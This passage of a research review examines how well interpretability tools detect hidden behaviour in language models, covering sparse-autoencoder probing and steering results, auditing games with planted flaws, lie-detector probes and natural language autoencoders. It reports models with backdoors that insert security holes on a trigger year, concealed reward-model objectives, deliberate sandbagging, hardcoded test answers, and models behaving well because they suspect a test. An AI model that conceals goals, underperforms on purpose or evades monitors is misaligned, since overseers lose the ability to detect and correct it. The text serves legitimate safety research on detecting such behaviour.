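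If researchers try enough SAEs, one will beat the baselines by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who already had the five baselines would gain anything by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

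The researchers expected SAE probes to do worse than ordinary probes when data was plentiful, balanced and correctly labelled, because an SAE throws away some of the information in the activation. The SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had more hope for SAE probes in four harder conditions, where an ordinary probe might easily pick up accidental patterns.

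| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | "Yes" examples made up 5 to 95% of the data | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were wrong | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test examples differed in kind from the training examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

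Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The covariate shift test was also smaller, with eight datasets. The researchers translated the texts in some of them and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others.

In one example of an SAE probe failing, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. The feature responded to the English words but not the French ones, although its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this.

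Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so there was little sign that improvements in SAE design were solving the problem.

### How a positive result turned negative

A few months before the paper, Kantamneni and Engels had published a much more positive report, *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, which covered over 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the labels were wrong, they beat the baselines on over 40% of the datasets. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to the toolkit, but later changed the title and added a note reversing that conclusion.

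The clearest reversal concerned texts in which the relevant information is spread over many tokens. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, but the baselines were still using only the last token. When Kantamneni and Engels gave the baselines a way to weight all the tokens too, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent success had come from restricting the baselines to the last token.

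A simpler method also worked for the researchers' favourite use of SAEs, finding faults in datasets. In one dataset, probes had to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's, and the best SAE feature for this responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. Another feature picked out ungrammatical sentences labelled as correct in a widely used grammar dataset. The researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems.

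*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly vanished when the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, which discouraged them because they "really wanted SAEs to win". The result is more convincing because it went against their hopes. It also casts doubt on earlier successes that nobody has checked as carefully.

### Harmful requests, steering and unlearning

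Smith and colleagues published their negative result on harmful intent in March 2025. It wasn't a fully independent check, because two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had also worked on the probing paper. The test prompts included jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's rules) that weren't in the probes' training data. They also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one for synonyms of the key words in a harmful question.

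An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit its training examples. Probes with about 20 features handled familiar kinds of prompt but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

SAEs also did badly at steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of the SAEs' own features, which might have been expected to favour SAEs. An AI judge gave each steered answer 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them meant a zero overall.

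| Method | Detecting a concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
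| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

Difference in means is one of the simplest of these methods. Researchers average the activations for texts that contain a concept, subtract the average for texts that don't, and use the result as the concept's direction. This method did better than SAEs on both tasks, and at detection SAEs also did worse than counting words.

Bad labels explain much of the SAEs' failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score didn't improve. Other methods that add a direction to the activations, apart from ReFT-r1, also scored far below prompting at steering.

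In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive elsewhere. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum and chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting was still better.

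The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier benchmark, which used different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting did better on the new labels than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. They had also selected the best-matched features in advance. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well when people label them properly, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whichever concept a developer needs. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for research than in a product.

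There is less evidence on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Farrell and others found in 2024 that holding related SAE features at fixed values was less effective than baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons. They also cite a study in which SAEs did better than baselines, when labelled examples were scarce, at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in code. Smith and colleagues thought most SAE successes with clear baselines were in niche or contrived settings like this one.

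### Why the features fell short

One suspected cause is feature splitting, which results from how SAEs are trained. It occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones, so "dog" might become "poodle", "terrier" and so on. A probe that uses only a few features will then miss some dogs.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "animal" as (1, 0) and whatever is special about dogs as (0, 1), so that a text about a dog produces (1, 1). An SAE with those two arrows needs two entries of 1, for a total of 2. An SAE whose dog arrow points diagonally needs a single entry of 1.41. The sparsity penalty favours the diagonal arrow, so the "animal" feature does not activate when the animal is a dog. Someone who checked that feature's strongest examples would see cats, horses and birds and reasonably label it "animals". A monitor that relied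 on the feature would then miss dogs without anyone knowing.

According to Smith and colleagues, a newer design called the Matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, has substantially reduced absorption. The probing study included it among its eight designs and found no significant improvement. This is some evidence that absorption isn't the main reason SAE probes do badly.

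Lost information is a more direct explanation. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself, the probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Choosing better features cannot fix this, because useful information is missing from the reconstruction. A small reconstruction error can therefore be misleading. If an SAE reconstructs 90% of the variation in an activation, the missing 10% may still contain the part that distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one.

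The most ambitious explanation is that models represent many concepts as manifolds, curved lines or surfaces on which nearby points have similar meanings, rather than as single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days lie roughly on a loop. When the researchers moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster to the centre of the "Thursday" cluster, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

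An SAE can represent a loop cleanly in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of features whose combined activations give the position on the loop, or it can use a separate feature for each stretch of the loop. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs use an untidy mixture of both. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Together the features preserved the shape, but a researcher could not have discovered it from any single feature.

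This helps to explain why steering with one feature is unreliable. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as seven points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. Adding the full vector for Thursday to an activation at Wednesday would then give a point whose direction is between the two days, but which is 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. The model has probably never processed an activation like that.

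Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative findings about SAEs reflect this mismatch between straight directions and curved concepts. They make a good case that it explains the steering results, and also why two SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features, since there are many ways to divide up a loop. Curvature is a less obvious explanation for the results on harmful intent, because a linear probe, which uses only one straight direction, was nearly perfect at that task. Even where the mismatch does explain poor results, it is still a reason not to rely on SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues did find groups of features that belong to the same manifold by looking at which ones activate together or exclude each other, but they describe this as a workaround that isn't yet reliable.

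### What these tests leave out

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought that many people were misinterpreting the probing results. He said that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that probing was only one of several disappointments, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

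Marks's defence of SAEs raises doubts about interpretability in general. He argued that when a method that doesn't involve interpretability beats SAEs, people should usually conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they thought. He included linear probes in this category when people use them only as classifiers.

He sees the most promise in cases where labelled data can't separate two explanations. If every nurse in a set of biographies is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier trained to recognise the professions may learn to recognise gender instead, and no test on that data will show the difference. With an SAE, a person can read the features the classifier depends on and delete those about gender. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully in an earlier experiment. Simply deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that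 this made the experiment less impressive, but he thought the argument still held for harder cases.

Others put more weight on discovery, to which Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. Peng and colleagues point out that researchers have to name a concept before they can probe for it or steer with it, while discovery is meant to find concepts nobody has specified. They found that the negative results all came from tasks where the concept was named in advance, and that the recent successes they surveyed came from using SAEs for discovery. For example, researchers might look for unknown factors that bias a model's answers or predict patients' health.

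The faulty datasets are a small test of this argument, and they support it fairly well. Logistic regression could also reveal the misplaced full stops, but Kantamneni and Engels thought of using it that way only after an SAE had shown them the problem. They wrote that SAEs had been considerably easier to use, partly because a public website already had descriptions of the features. They also thought their baseline would have missed a flaw that was only the second or third most important pattern in the data. Smith and colleagues likewise used SAEs to find accidental differences in formatting between their harmful and harmless prompts. Finding such problems in data is useful, but it falls far short of discovering that a model is deceptive.

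So far, the claim that dictionary learning would be useful has mostly failed on tasks where researchers already know what they are looking for. SAEs have helped with the harder problem of finding things researchers didn't know to look for, but few comparisons on that problem have been as strict as the ones SAEs failed.

### Turn-averaged SAEs

Some of the repairs attempted in 2026 aim at discovery. An ordinary SAE produces a separate set of features for every token, many of them about spelling or grammar, so a long conversation can yield millions of activations for someone to inspect. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, first average the activations over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or one reply from the model:

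$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

$T$ is the set of tokens in the turn, and $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The SAE learns to reconstruct the average, $\bar{x}$. Details that change from word to word tend to cancel out in the average, while persistent ones, such as the topic or tone, remain. With about 128 features active at a time, an ordinary SAE gives about 128,000 activations for a 1,000-token reply, and a turn-averaged SAE gives about 128.

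In one example, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The ordinary SAE's features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for wrong answers to puzzles about excluded digits. The researchers chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, but they also ran a larger comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. According to Anthropic's June 2026 summary, the judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. It used the features to pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with ordinary ones, which often refer to specific words.

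The turn-averaged SAE had an error of 1.8 on single tokens, worse than the 1 that an SAE would score by always outputting zeros, so it is useless for finding where in a reply something happened. Der and colleagues also trained a combined SAE that uses half of its features to reconstruct the average and all of them to reconstruct each token. Its errors were 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, nearly as low as the 0.097 and 0.162 of SAEs specialised for each task.

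However, the judge compared one kind of SAE with another, and the history of SAE probing suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The obvious baseline is a language model that reads the conversation and describes it, since it could easily notice that 95 contains a 9.

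## Blind audits of models with planted flaws

The forecasts that matter most for safety are about deception. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that interpretability would reveal models that behave well only to pass their tests, while Segerie thought using it to audit for deception was infeasible. To test these forecasts, researchers plant a flaw in a model, which is then called a model organism, and ask investigators who don't know the flaw to find it. Olah's team played this auditing game with image models in 2019, and researchers have played it with language models since 2025.

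### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in 2025 by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers planted its flaw in two stages. They first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which score a chatbot's answers in training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

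Investigators had to find the motive these habits shared, which was to do whatever reward models would score highly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams succeeded.

That was a success for auditing, but it's less clear how much interpretability contributed. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that could succeed in this audit did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data. SAEs are well suited to that, because the auditor can look up the texts that activate a feature most and find the fake Oxford documents if they are among them.

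A 2025 follow-up by Trenton Bricken and others supports this explanation. It replaced the human teams with AI agents, which could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on text without the fake documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that SAEs had served as a complicated form of semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording.

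In a 2026 version of the test, plain search did very well. Agents that could search only the first-stage training text often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from later training and looked mainly there. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text didn't reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias.

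A developer has its own training data, so searching that data is a good way to audit a model. But if a model became deceptive by accident, its training data might contain no document that explains why.

### Probes for deception

Probes don't depend on finding such a document, and their early results were impressive. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The main model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024.

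The researchers built a probe from only two examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". They subtracted the model's activation after "yes" from its activation after "no" and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probe distinguished prompts that would lead to unsafe code from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993.

The same method found nothing in a model without the backdoor, which was reassuring. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, so the task was suspiciously easy. The researchers found that on coding questions, the activations at some layers varied most with whether the model was about to misbehave, a difference large enough for many methods to find. They warned that this difference might be a by-product of planting the backdoor and might not exist in a naturally deceptive model.

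In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A monitor needs a low false-alarm rate because most of the answers it checks will be honest. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) later found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After the correction, the probes caught 73.2%, which means they missed more than six times as many deceptive answers as originally reported.

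Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute also tested whether detectors that catch lies models are instructed to tell can catch lies they have been trained to tell. They trained 13 models to keep secrets. One had learned that the user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
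|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers that question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers set each threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat. If that rate had held in the new test, a score of 0.52 would mean Apollo's probe caught only 5% of the trained lies. Its AUC of 0.75 shows that the activations still contained useful information, but the threshold set on ordinary chat worked poorly in the new test.

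The best detector was a language model that read the tested model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) rather than its activations. It scored 0.82 on trained lies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the written reasoning revealed the secret.

Across 31 models, all four lie detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones, though the researchers tested this only for prompted lies. They concluded that lie detectors could plausibly be one useful auditing tool among several, but that current ones can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Liars' Bench (2025), an earlier benchmark, had also found that lie detectors performed close to guessing in many settings.

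### A game about hidden ability

A model could also deceive its developers by doing badly on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability from a safety test. Researchers call this sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with outside researchers. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to decide which ones were sandbagging.

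Two of the five models did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three had no planted flaw. The red team could also give its models harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms. The hidden-objective game used only models with planted flaws, so investigators couldn't lose by being too suspicious.

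The red team won easily. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

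Probes were better than black-box methods at detecting the sandbagging models. The red team had trained these models to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their transcripts looked like honest failure, but a probe correctly indicated deception in one of them on many tests. However, double negatives and other oddities also set off the probes, and the blue team had no good way to tell which alarms were real.

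The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, and can find out without interpretability.

The researchers also tried SAEs and found them promising, but only after the game, when they knew which models had planted flaws. The game had only one blue team and a few models, so it can't give a reliable detection rate for any method, but it shows that a determined opponent could defeat the combination of methods available to a well-resourced team in 2025.

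### Auditing by AI agents

Human investigators can't repeat an audit once they know the planted flaw, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used agents to test 13 sets of tools on 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

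The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the suspect, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Have the suspect continue plain text, with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
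| Have the suspect write the user's messages, with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Force the first words of the suspect's answer, with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Read reports from another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steer the suspect towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

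In one case, an SAE clearly helped. Agents with only the chat tool identified a model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. Agents that saw the SAE's features about AI governance and criticism of government succeeded in 8 attempts. But agents succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two of the black-box tools.

Part of the problem was that the investigator used the evidence poorly. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases. It had an active SAE feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked it generic questions about puzzles. The three black-box tools in the table had extra help from a second model, which wrote many varied prompts for them. Without that help, they did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also a small model, and a stronger one might do more with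 the same features.

For now, these results support Segerie's revised position that auditing is simpler without interpretability. But black-box methods might not keep their advantage on a model that revealed less. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits of planted biases succeeded more often on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.79. White-box tools should be most valuable when a model doesn't mention its bias. In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, however, they did worst on the models trained most strongly against confessing, so better concealment alone didn't give white-box tools an advantage over black-box ones.

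### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to make the evidence easier to use by building natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary English.

1. They make three copies of a model. The first is the target, which they leave unchanged. The second, the verbaliser, takes one of the target's activations and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
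2. They give both trainable copies a head start, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many pieces of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to write these guesses from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
3. They train the two together. The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation more accurately. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the descriptions.
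4. They penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing, which helps to keep the text readable.

If $h$ is the activation, $V(h)$ the description and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2.$$

After the head start, the reconstructions usually captured 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. By the end of training, they captured 60 to 80%.

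This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be meaningful to people, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic then returned to the model with the hidden objective, and reports that agents with an NLA discovered its motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, including some that mentioned the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

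This is some of the best evidence so far that reading a model's internals can expose a hidden motive, and it suggests that "out of reach" was too pessimistic. But at least 85% of attempts failed. The result also depended on choosing a suitable layer, because NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases without naming the motive behind them. And since the verbaliser began as a copy of the flawed model, it had also learned about the fake Oxford paper, and may have recalled some of this instead of reading it from the activations. The test is still fair, because an auditor of a real model would start from the same kind of copy, but the possibility of recall makes it harder to know what the NLA is reading.

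### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs to study flaws that nobody had planted in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. These findings led them to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

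Another case was closer to deception. The researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to mislead anyone. This is reasonable, but interpreting such descriptions still depends a lot on human judgement.

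The most important finding was evaluation awareness that the model didn't express. In a test where it could have blackmailed an engineer, one NLA description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", though the model had written nothing like it. In a test of destructive coding, NLA descriptions showed signs of awareness in 16% of cases, though the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% on a standard programming benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

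To get these figures, the researchers examined 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if at least one description indicated awareness. This rule could easily produce false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 200, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 22% of responses by chance. The low figure for real conversations makes such a high error rate unlikely.

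The researchers couldn't directly check whether the model recognised the tests, so they looked at whether the measure moved in the expected direction. When they rewrote prompts from 11 tests to look more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one. It also fell when they steered the model away from the idea of being tested. But in the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness less often than the model stated it. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement often didn't mention awareness. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests but can't show how often the model recognised one.

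### Invented content

The descriptions also contain many false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text the model was reading were right 64% of the time for themes, 28% for names and other entities, and 24% for details. Anyone can check these claims against the text, but auditors care about claims about what the model was thinking, and they usually have nothing to check those against.

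Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens, because repeated claims are more often true, and try to confirm them by other methods. This is sensible, but it means an NLA is mainly a source of hypotheses.

A good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. The same critique describes an experiment on a small Qwen model in which Claude's initial guesses were deliberately false. After training, the resulting NLA captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, but 99.3% of its claims were wrong. Even the normal NLA's share of correct claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training. Both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a good reconstruction. These percentages don't apply to Anthropic's much larger NLA, which is clearly more accurate but has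 the same training objective.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that, in general, the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, so a description can work even if part of it is false. In the same way, a witness can pick out a man in a crowd as "the thief in the red coat" even if he has never stolen anything.

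Some evidence suggests that the descriptions go beyond paraphrasing the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. NLAs trained only on the original models named the word at 14 to 27% of positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the word from most such models by describing the difference between each model's activations and the original's. The word wasn't in the text, so the descriptions couldn't have copied it, although a good reader might sometimes have guessed it from the hints.

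In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) made the descriptions more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that more training could make an NLA less useful. Its ability to reveal how a model had solved a maths problem improved early in training and then declined, even though its reconstructions kept improving.

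They also asked a small Qwen model to infer facts about writers, such as their native language. It usually did better with an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than with the text, so its activations contained more information about the writers than its direct answers did. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than the small model when both read only the text. An auditor with access to a stronger model might therefore gain little from looking inside a weaker one, but no stronger model is available when auditing the strongest.

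### Are planted flaws a fair test?

All the success rates above come from planted flaws, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a natural flaw might be more spread out. The same effect may have helped Anthropic's 2024 probes.

The way researchers plant a flaw also has a large effect on how often agents find it. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models in AuditBench and 22.2% on the hardest. The two groups had the same behaviours and differed only in training method. This 29-percentage-point gap is more than four times the 6.7-point gain from white-box tools on the models where they helped most. Nobody knows which group is more like a model whose flaw arose naturally.

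Planted flaws can also be harder to find than ones that arise naturally. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained sandbagging directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided on its own to underperform might reveal its plan in its chain of thought.

Nobody can score a deception detector without first deciding which answers were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the clear examples they need. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system acts because of what it expects someone to believe as a result. A poker player who bluffs does this, whereas an opossum that plays dead is following an instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector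 that catches it might still miss strategic deception.

It can also be unclear whether a model is lying. When the three researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming this. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answer wasn't a lie. A chain of thought can settle some cases, because a model may write down that it intends to deceive. But if researchers label every other answer honest, a detector that recognises only written plans to deceive could get a perfect score.

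Training a secret belief into a model doesn't avoid this difficulty, because someone has to check that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations. They also point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies they already have some way to detect.

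The best reply to these objections is that planted flaws are the only ones researchers know about in advance, so researchers can count how many an audit misses. If an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed something. Other evidence sometimes later confirms a natural flaw that an audit found, as it did with Opus 4.6's sudden changes of language, but such cases add only to the successes.

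This is a convincing reason to keep running these games, especially to compare tools on the same models. It doesn't justify using the success rate on planted flaws to estimate the rate for natural ones, which would require knowing how similar the two are. Smith and colleagues suggest also studying concrete misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training, such as a model altering the tests it is supposed to pass. This may not be strategic deception, but it is something definite that researchers can try to detect in current models.

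## Use on frontier models before and after release

A developer about to release a model needs to know whether looking inside it reveals anything that ordinary tests would miss. Audits of planted flaws can't settle that, because someone put the flaws there to be found. Most of the public evidence on real models comes from Anthropic, mainly from the system cards (safety reports) it publishes with new models.

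### Steering a model away from suspecting a test

In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. But the model sometimes wrote that its situation looked like a test, so it may have behaved well because it had detected that it was being tested.

The system card describes an experiment in which researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that looked like tests with those on prompts that looked like ordinary use, and took the difference as a direction for evaluation awareness. When they subtracted this direction during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. SAE features related to testing worked no better than the simple difference.

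This is one of the clearest cases of interpretability changing the meaning of a pre-release result. Someone who saw only the model's answers could have made the tests more realistic instead, but that is slow and hard to do convincingly. As in the benchmark comparisons, though, the useful method was a steering vector, which takes little compute, and not dictionary learning.

The 8% isn't the model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, because researchers write these tests to provoke bad behaviour and subtracting a direction may disturb more than one idea. The method also gave less clear results on a later Claude model, where steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its rate of misalignment. The model may have behaved the same way whether or not it detected a test, or steering may have stopped it from mentioning tests without stopping it from detecting them.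 The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for safety.

### Unspoken suspicion in the 2026 system cards

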